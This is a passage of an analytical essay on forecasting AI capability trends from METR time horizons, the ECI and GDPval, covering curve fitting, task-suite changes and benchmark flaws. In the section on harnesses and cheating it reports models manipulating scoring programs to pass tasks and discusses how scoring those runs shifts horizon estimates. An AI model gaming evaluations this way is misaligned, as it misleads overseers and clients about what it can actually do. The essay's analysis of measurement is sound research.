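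Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Any series that starts in 2024 includes most of this easier range, because GPT-4o, one of its early models, had a horizon of about six minutes. This may have made progress look faster than it would have on tasks of steadily rising difficulty.

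*How to game the METR plot* shows that a model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks. In METR's original suite, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the best models crossed in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The post attributes this to the model's failure on all six tasks between two and four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests.

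The post also argues that METR's method produces exponential growth almost automatically. According to the post, each model's overall score is enough to recover the trend, without knowing which tasks the model solved. A METR employee replied that curves other than the logistic also give an exponential trend, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate. This answers the charge that the logistic curve creates the trend, but it also makes the trend look less dramatic. According to a commenter, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point gain from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a threefold increase in the time horizon. The exponential trend therefore reflects how task lengths are distributed as well as how fast models improve.

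### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The method behind the ECI needs no human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* works much like a rating system for chess players who have never met but have opponents in common. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

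A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores climb from low to high over a smaller range of capability. The paper fits all these numbers at once so that predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

The fit puts GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 3, it would predict 18% and 84%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and 66 on the other. Covering the full range of models therefore takes easy tests to distinguish the weak ones and hard tests to distinguish the strong ones, with some models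 evaluated on both to place the tests on a common scale.

The formula also shows how quickly a benchmark saturates. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the capability of frontier models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the best score on the imaginary benchmark would rise from 10% to 90% in about 2.7 years.

The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper sets the scale by fixing WinoGrande's values, and the published ECI rescales the numbers again. A model with twice the index value of another is therefore not twice as capable, but differences between values can be compared. For example, the step from GPT-4 to o1-mini is about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

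Equal steps on the index may not be equally useful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so none can settle whether capability itself is growing exponentially. This objection is less serious for a forecaster who only wants a date, because stretching the scale changes the shape of the trend but not when a model reaches a given point on the scale. It is harder to find the point that matches human work when the index has no human level.

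One solution is to convert the index into time horizons. The paper converts an index score C to minutes with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. METR measured 2.3 hours with its original task suite and 3.6 with the next. The fit is good (R² = 0.85), and a rise of 0.55 index units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about four months. But every weakness in the human task times also affects the converted values.

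A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. A forecast about illustration, for example, could be wrong if the index rose mainly because of coding gains. Differences between measures can also help show where progress is concentrated. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos's result on METR's chart caused alarm but its ECI score was close to the trend, which suggests an advance concentrated in software.

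### Which models and which years

Even a frontier series can miss records. In May 2026, METR listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a time horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models. Noise also biases the series upward, because a model whose estimate is too high by chance is more likely to set a record and enter the series. If uncertainty grows over time, as it has for time horizons, this bias can raise the recent end of the trend line more than the early end.

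Developers also have better models than the public does. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released and estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

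The start date can matter more than the choice of models. METR's revision of January 2026 allows a direct comparison:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Time for a tenfold increase, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 21 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 14 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 months |

The new-suite figure for 2019 uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the time for a tenfold increase by more than half. Estimates differ even when they are based on the same release. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but a doubling time of 89 days is equivalent to growth of about seventeenfold a year.

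A late start suits a forecaster who believes that something changed, but it leaves fewer points. The new suite had only 11 models that were the best at their release, and the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 already runs from 107 to 161 days. Picking the start date after seeing where the line bends makes the recent slope look more certain than it is. Unless there is an independent reason for one date, it is better to show the result for several. (Whether the faster pace will last is a separate question.)

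Two series with different start dates also can't show that one developer is ahead. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with 14 on Epoch's version. But OpenAI's series starts in August 2025 and Epoch's in late 2024.

### Harnesses, faulty items and cheating

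In January 2026, METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Most models' shifts were within the noise, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. On the new suite, each of the three models that METR ran under both systems had almost the same horizon under both. The change of software therefore explains little of the new trend. METR could establish this only because it had run some models under both systems, which a forecaster who takes scores from several publishers usually can't do.

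Published comparisons may also score models on different sets of tasks. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, including the other nine could move its score by up to 3.7 points either way. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

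Faulty items lower the highest score a model can properly earn. If a scorer rejects correct answers on 8% of the items, a perfect model gets 92%, so a forecast of when models will reach 95% is meaningless. When strong models from different developers stall at about the same score and fail the same items, those items may be faulty. Contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training, raises scores. A contaminated model often does much better on published items than on new ones of the same kind. A score above the maximum that faulty items should allow is especially suspicious, because the model may have memorised the wrong answers.

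A developer can inflate a score without seeing the test items. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of METR's tasks are public and that developers already train heavily on similar work. The trend may then be accurate for those tasks but overstate progress on others.

Some models cheat, for example by manipulating the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, but testers still have to decide how to count them. Suppose that in 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds without cheating 8 times, cheats 6 times and fails 6 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers drop those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The choice could therefore put the model's 50% horizon below or above eight hours.

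When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is over a year of progress even at 89 days per doubling. For a forecast about human work, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, since a faked result is worthless to a client. Dropping the runs with cheating assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as failures could still underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. The forecaster has to apply the same rule to every model in the series.

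### When the tasks change

By 2026 METR's suite was itself close to saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours around Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The upper end is so high because the model had failed few tasks, and failures are needed to estimate where success drops to half. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Small technical choices also matter more for long horizons. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less.

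Marcus suggests looking at the 80% horizon instead, which the suite can still measure. That would postpone the problem. At GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 between the two horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, which would reach 16 hours after only two and a half more doublings.

The other remedy is to add harder tasks, which can change the trend. In the January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, some of which had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. With the new suite, the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals. But a line through just those two models would have a doubling time of 6.2 months with the old figures and 4.9 with the new ones. METR attributes the changes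 mainly to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

A doubling time is therefore specific to the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, where a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans. Agreement this close supports the claim of rapid exponential growth, but it is too rough to settle whether a forecaster should use four months or six.

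METR changed its tasks again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks, tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that call for judgement, where models are weaker.

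The new figure may look like a slowdown from January's 89 days, or 2.9 months, only because the tasks are different. The safest way to find out is to run the older models on the new suite. Attaching the new points to the old line would mix the effect of the tasks with that of progress. Forecasters sometimes try to fix this by rescaling, so that if models tested on both suites score 30% higher on the new one, all the new results are divided by 1.3. This works only if the change of tasks affects every model by the same factor, but January's change lowered GPT-4's horizon by about a third and raised GPT-5's by more than half.

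## Fitting a curve and reading off a date

To fit a curve, a forecaster has to decide what stays the same from year to year. Choosing a straight line means assuming the score rises by the same number of points each year. Choosing an exponential curve means assuming it grows by the same percentage. Choosing a logit line means assuming the odds of success grow by the same factor. These assumptions often give similar dates for a threshold in the middle of the scale and very different dates for one near the top.

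### Three curves

With t for time in years, the curves are:

- **Linear**: y = a + bt
- **Exponential**: y = a·e^(bt), so that log y follows a straight line
- **Logit-linear**: log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

A linear fit is defensible for a measure with no nearby limit, such as the ECI, or for a percentage over a short stretch in the middle of its range. An exponential fit suits a positive quantity without an upper limit, such as a time horizon or training compute. Neither fits a rising percentage for long, because both eventually pass 100%.

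The logit line always stays between 0% and 100%, and it also has a theoretical basis. In the formula behind the ECI, the logit of a model's score rises linearly with its capability, so if capability grows by a constant amount each year, the logit does too. The score then rises slowly while most tasks are too hard, quickly while many are just within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest are left.

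A score p that follows a logit line with slope b rises at a rate of b·p(1 − p) a year. If b is 1.12, the rate is 28 percentage points a year at a score of 50%, 10 points at 90% and about 1 point at 99%. The rate changes by less than a fifth between 30% and 70%, so a straight line works well enough in that range. The logit line assumes a ceiling of exactly 100%, and a curve with an unknown ceiling is much harder to fit.

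### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, is a good test case because its scale includes a human level. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, up to a maximum of five. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers.

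Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable a professional produced in response. In one request, reproduced on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026), a private golf club in Hawaii asks a concierge to turn a file of instructions and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

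The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Another expert from the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts every task three times and three experts grade each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The main result is the win-or-tie rate, and 50% is the threshold for parity.

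### From two scores to a date

The rates most often quoted are 13.7% for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and 38.8% for GPT-5, from August 2025. Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* reports the first as wins and ties. A table of costs in the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues lists 12.5% and 39.0% instead. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) states in one place that performance more than doubled between the two models and in another that it more than tripled. The increase is a factor of 2.8 using the quoted rates and 3.1 using those in the table. Using the table's rates instead of the quoted ones moves the projected crossing by only about two weeks.

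GPT-5 came out 451 days after GPT-4o. On the quoted figures, the rate rose 25.1 points in that time, or 20.3 points a year. At that pace the remaining 11.2 points take another 201 days, so the straight line reaches 50% on 24 February 2026.

For the logit line, the forecaster first converts the two rates:

log(0.137 / 0.863) = −1.84 and log(0.388 / 0.612) = −0.46

The logit rose by 1.38 in the 451 days between GPT-4o and GPT-5, or 1.12 a year. It reaches zero at 50%, so it has 0.46 left to rise. At the same rate that takes 148 days, which gives a date of 2 January 2026. GPT-4o won or tied about 16 comparisons for every 100 it lost, and GPT-5 about 63. Extending the logit line means assuming that this number triples every year.

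| Curve through GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Reaches 50% | Prediction for 11 December 2025 | Prediction for 23 April 2026 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 24 February 2026 | 46% | 53% | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| Logit line | 2 January 2026 | 48% | 58% | August 2028 | February 2030 |
| Exponential | 25 November 2025 | 52% | 71% | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's reported result | | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | | |

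The straight line also fails when extended backward. GPT-4 came out 14 months before GPT-4o, and the line implies a win-or-tie rate of −10% for GPT-4. The logit line gives a plausible 4%.

### Why the forecasts were too low

All three curves were far too low for GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* lists its rate as 70.9%. The straight line reaches that level in March 2027, about 15 months late, and the logit line in October 2026, about 10 months late. The exponential came closest, but that is no reason to trust it, since it passes 100% in September 2026.

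About half of the miss comes from starting with GPT-5, which was never the best model on GDPval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had come out two days earlier and scored 47.6%. Lines fitted from GPT-4o through Claude Opus 4.1 cross 50% around the beginning of September 2025. For December, the straight line predicts 57% and the logit line 60%, which is still too low but much closer. This is the usual argument for fitting only frontier models. Some of Claude's lead may be due to the harness, though. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its own app, to include its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

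Part of the remaining miss may come from faults that were easy to fix. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Prompting the model to inspect its files before submitting them removed the black squares, cut the share of badly formatted PowerPoint files to 64% and raised the win rate by five points. Increasing GPT-5's reasoning effort gave it up to 6.1 more points. A trend line through earlier scores can't show that so many points could be gained so easily.

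OpenAI also reports that it trained an experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether its GDPval results would improve, and they did. If the company later trained its public models in a similar way, their GDPval scores could have risen faster than their general ability.

Later results were well above the old trend, but progress came in jumps. OpenAI lists both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 70.9%, and GPT-5.4 at 83.0%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5, so differences of two or three points probably mean little. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the logit rose by about 3.1 a year, nearly three times as fast as before.

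These figures come from OpenAI, which sells most of the models in question. They are comparable with the 2025 figures only if the grading stayed the same. OpenAI has an automated grader that agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. The grader is less reliable on strong OpenAI models, possibly because language models tend to favour their own output. A switch from human to automated grading could therefore be mistaken for progress.

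### What two points cannot tell

Each of the three curves has two adjustable numbers, so each can be fitted exactly to any two suitable points. Fitting them to two points therefore gives no evidence about which curve is right, no scatter from which to estimate an error, and no way to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Adding a third point doesn't always improve the forecast. Patwardhan and colleagues' table of costs also includes OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 35.2%. In that table, the rate rose by 24.5 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 but by only 12.3 points a year from o3 to GPT-5. A forecaster who noticed this in September 2025 could reasonably have concluded that progress was slowing. Extending the more recent pace would have put parity at the end of June 2026, which is four months later than the line through two points gave and further from what happened.

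Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's models as "roughly linear". That is a fair summary of scores between 12% and 39%, but a logistic curve is also nearly straight in that range, so a forecaster can't tell from these scores which curve to use at 90%.

### Close to 100%, the curve decides

The straight line and the logit line through GPT-4o and GPT-5 reach 50% less than two months apart, 95% three months apart, and 99% more than a year and a half apart. The logit line reaches 50% before the straight line but reaches 99% after it. The straight line takes ten weeks to go from 95% to 99% because it rises by the same number of points each week. The logit line takes almost 18 months because the odds have to rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

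A forecaster can use either curve for a threshold near 50% and focus on getting better data. If the threshold is 99%, the forecaster needs a separate reason to choose one curve over the other, because both fit mid-range scores about equally well.

The choice of data can matter even more. A straight line through GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 reaches 100% in mid-September 2026. A logit line through the same two models reaches 95% in early November 2026 and 99% in July 2027. The logit line through GPT-4o and GPT-5 reaches 99% two and a half years later than that. All these dates assume that a rate of 99% is possible, which depends on how consistently people judge the work.

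Using a rating instead of a percentage can avoid the ceiling. Artificial Analysis publishes its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a score of 1,890. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. An Elo rating is a logit in different units, so it has no upper limit and a straight line can fit it for years. Like the ECI, though, a rating based only on comparisons among models has no score that marks human level.

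### What the 50% line means

Even if the forecast date is accurate, reaching 50% on GDPval shows something fairly narrow. Four features of the benchmark affect how to interpret that rate.

**Ties count as success.** *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) calls GPT-5.2's 70.9% a "win rate against industry professionals", but OpenAI's table labels it as wins or ties. Epoch AI shows wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a model wins as often as it loses when its win-or-tie rate is 55%. At the rates of progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5, models would reach 55% two or three months after reaching 50%.

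**Win rates vary by file format.** According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% to 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 had 22%. If that 22% had risen at the pace of GPT-5's overall logit trend, it would have reached 50% in September 2026, almost nine months after the overall rate. The occupations and tasks also differ between formats, so the gap doesn't prove that models are worse at writing than at making slides. Still, a forecast about written advice, for example, shouldn't rely on the overall score.

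**The tasks are fully specified and one-shot.** The prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model gets no feedback on a draft. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested shorter prompts, which averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find the data in a reference file. GPT-5 did worse on these and struggled in particular to work out the context. GDPval also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to colleagues. Win rates fall as tasks get longer, so a test with more multi-day projects would have produced a later date.

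Pairs of experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that each expert identifies the better deliverable with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 71% when q is 0.82. Under this assumption, scores would range from 18% for a model whose work was always worse to 82% for one whose work was always better.

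The real results lie outside those limits, with GPT-4o below 18% and GPT-5.5 above 82% (though ties help GPT-5.5). Experts must therefore be more consistent when the difference in quality is large, and agreement was highest for the weakest models. Inconsistent grading pulls scores towards 50%, which hardly moves the date of the crossing but could keep a model from ever reaching 99%.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised the AI could have marked its work up or down.

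### Other thresholds on the same data

The same experiment can give much earlier dates for other thresholds. A professional might try the model first and do the task alone if the result isn't good enough. For the 220 tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If w is the share of attempts that are good enough and the model's running time is negligible, the expected time is 109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes. Trying the model first therefore saves time once w exceeds 109/404, or about 27%.

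The lines through GPT-4o and GPT-5 pass 27% in January and February 2025, about a year before they reach 50%. This fits the results, in which OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, saved about 2% of the time, GPT-5 saved about 11%, and GPT-4o would have made experts slower. The calculation leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, and it treats any model output that loses to the human expert's as useless.

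Many of the deliverables that lost to human work were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who rated 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were acceptable but weaker than the human work, and in 23% of cases the new experts preferred the AI's version. If the sample is typical, about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables (29% of the 61% that lost) were unfit for use, and the other 82% were at least acceptable. By that standard, GPT-5 was already doing well in August 2025, when it was still 11 points short of parity.

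About 3% of the losing deliverables, or 2% of the total, were catastrophic failures, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. The win-or-tie rate counts each of these as one loss, the same as a loss caused by an ugly slide. An employer might well refuse to use a system that fails this badly in one job out of fifty, even if its win rate is 85%.

### Projecting success on thousands of tasks

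*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, uses a standard of acceptable work from the start and covers a far wider range of tasks. The July 2026 version begins with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words.

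People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers, without knowing that they came from AI. They judged how a hypothetical manager would see each answer, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers with at least this rating, all models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient: usable without edits and meets the minimum requirements | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's output, without edits | 49.7% |
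| 9 | Better than an average worker's output, without edits | 27.0% |

The results are based on about 61,000 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples. An answer that needs any editing gets 6 or less and counts as a failure, so "minimally sufficient" is stricter than "helpful". It is still a much lower standard than parity on GDPval, because raters here compare the answer with an imagined worker's, while GDPval graders compare it with a real expert's deliverable. This may explain why models did so badly on GDPval's plain-text tasks and so well here, where all the answers are plain text.

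For the projection, the study uses only the best models of each period and fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + δR + β log₁₀(T)

where p is the chance of success, R the model's release date and T the time the task takes a person. The number δ is the yearly gain in the logit, the same for tasks of every length. To project a success rate, the researchers start from its level in the second quarter of 2024 and add δ for each year.

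The study's projection can be checked using its rounded figures. On tasks of about an hour and a half, success rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. That is a rise of 0.44 on the logit scale in 1.25 years, or 0.35 a year. At that rate, the logit would be about 2.56 by mid-2030, which is a success rate of 93%. The study projects 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. A straight line through the same two success rates would reach 100% in mid-2029 and 109% a year later.

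At higher quality bars, the projections for 2030 fall to 85–96% for average-worker quality and 78–91% for superior quality. Converting these differences into delays requires the yearly gain in the logit at each bar. Doubling a task's length lowers the logit by 0.301 times the size of β, and models make up that loss in one doubling time. With the study's slopes and doubling times, the gain is about 0.39 a year for average-worker quality and 0.47 for superior quality. AI would then reach 88–97% at average-worker quality eight or nine months after reaching it at minimal quality, and at superior quality one and a half to two and a half years after. These figures are rough because the slopes come from all 41 models and the doubling times only from the best ones.

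Doubling times are easy to misread. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. But doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points here, compared with about 8 in METR's original data, so even a small improvement in the success rate doubles the length that models can handle. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

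The paper calls progress "even faster" at the higher quality bars, which is not quite consistent with its own advice. The doubling time falls from 2.7 months to 1.6 at superior quality, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, at 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at minimal quality.

The projected rates, like GDPval's 99%, lie outside the range of the data. The fitted success rates in 2024 were between 44% and 67% for tasks of nearly all lengths in the survey, and the upper end of the curve is an assumption. The researchers got similar results with another S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log, which is mildly reassuring. They regard their projection as an upper bound because it assumes recent progress will continue at the same pace.

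The 88% to 97% also applies only to work that the survey could include. The study left out more than a third of O*NET's tasks because GPT-4 classified them as offering too little for a language model to do. The rest became written exercises with all the necessary information in the prompt, without files to open or colleagues to ask. Installation, maintenance and repair therefore has the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, and legal work the lowest, at 50%. These rates don't show that AI will replace mechanics before lawyers, because the survey tested only the part of a mechanic's job that fits into a written answer.

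## Telling whether a trend will continue, slow down or speed up

All of these projections depend on the past pattern continuing, which is hard to test with past data because a curve that is about to flatten can look almost exactly like one that isn't.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Suppose a time horizon follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, early growth rate k and midpoint t₀:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

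Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the logistic curve's denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve nearly coincides with the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). Since y/E = 1 − y/L, the logistic curve is below this exponential by the fraction y/L. The gap is 10% when the curve is at a tenth of its ceiling and 50% at the midpoint.

For a horizon that starts out doubling every four months, the numbers are:

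| Share of the ceiling reached | Time from the midpoint | Exponential divided by logistic | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 months before | 1.01 | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 13 months before | 1.1 | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 months before | 1.3 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 8 months |
| 75% | 6 months after | 4 | 16 months |
| 90% | 13 months after | 10 | 40 months |

The gap between the exponential and the logistic curve grows from 10% to a factor of ten in about two years. For most of the time before the logistic curve's midpoint, the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about any one model. In METR (2026), the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old task suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 12 hours and the upper end is 66 hours, a ratio of 5.5. The exponential would stay inside an interval as wide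 as Opus 4.5's until the logistic curve had reached 57% of its ceiling, and inside one as wide as Opus 4.6's until it had reached 82%.

Several models together give more information than one because some of their errors cancel out, but errors that affect all recent models, such as those from a shortage of long tasks, remain. The forecaster also doesn't know in advance which exponential to compare the results with. A line fitted to those same results will shift with them as they start to bend away from the exponential, which hides part of the gap.

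The data are even less useful for estimating where a ceiling might be. If the best horizon so far is 12 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 120 hours is 10% below the exponential at that point, and one with a ceiling of 1,200 hours is 1% below. No current test can measure a difference that small. Yet at 40 hours a week, the lower ceiling is three weeks of human work and the higher one is more than half a year.

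### A forecast of a plateau

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the flattening had probably begun. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses METR's results for 15 frontier models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. METR had concluded that any inflection point, where growth stops steepening and begins to flatten, was far in the future. The paper fits a logistic curve to the horizons and puts that point at 6 June 2025.

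It also offers a reason for a plateau. In its main model, the horizon h of a reasoning model released on date d is

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is the capability of the base model, r is the contribution of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves. For models without reasoning, the r term is zero. The fit puts the midpoint of base capability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until they became too expensive to scale further, and reasoning then took over. Once reasoning matures too, progress stops unless another advance of the same size arrives.

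The paper supports this with a theorem. If capability is the product of several logistic components that mature one after another, it grows exponentially at first, more slowly each time a component passes its midpoint, and hardly at all after the last one. Growth in such a product can only slow down, so the theorem by itself doesn't explain why horizons grew faster from 2024. In the fitted model, the speed-up comes from the reasoning term, which switches on with o1-preview in September 2024.

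The logistic curve's closer fit is weaker evidence for a plateau than it looks. The simple logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper calculates these errors on the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. On the paper's scale, the newest models determine nearly all of the result. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes adds 190 to the sum of squares, whereas predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, that it tested its curves only on the data used to fit them, and that its main model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. It presents the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

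### What later models showed

The simple logistic curve failed almost immediately. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If this one passed that point in June 2025 and was close to GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes in August, its ceiling had to be below 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, which Understanding AI describes as twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2.

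METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 7.1 hours, still well below Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so this result alone doesn't strictly rule out a 7.1-hour ceiling. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours in June even when METR counted cheating as failure, which makes a ceiling of about seven hours hard to defend.

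The forecasting model with base and reasoning components is harder to judge because its forecasts nearly match METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low up to then. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, an AI model released six months after GPT-5 should have had a horizon of about 6.8 hours on the new suite.

The best evidence for the period after July comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's analysis of the company includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. With those models included, progress was faster after October 2025 than before it. That counts against a plateau starting in summer 2026, though the evidence covers only one company and mostly tasks whose answers are easy to check.

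### Slowdowns that forecasters called too early

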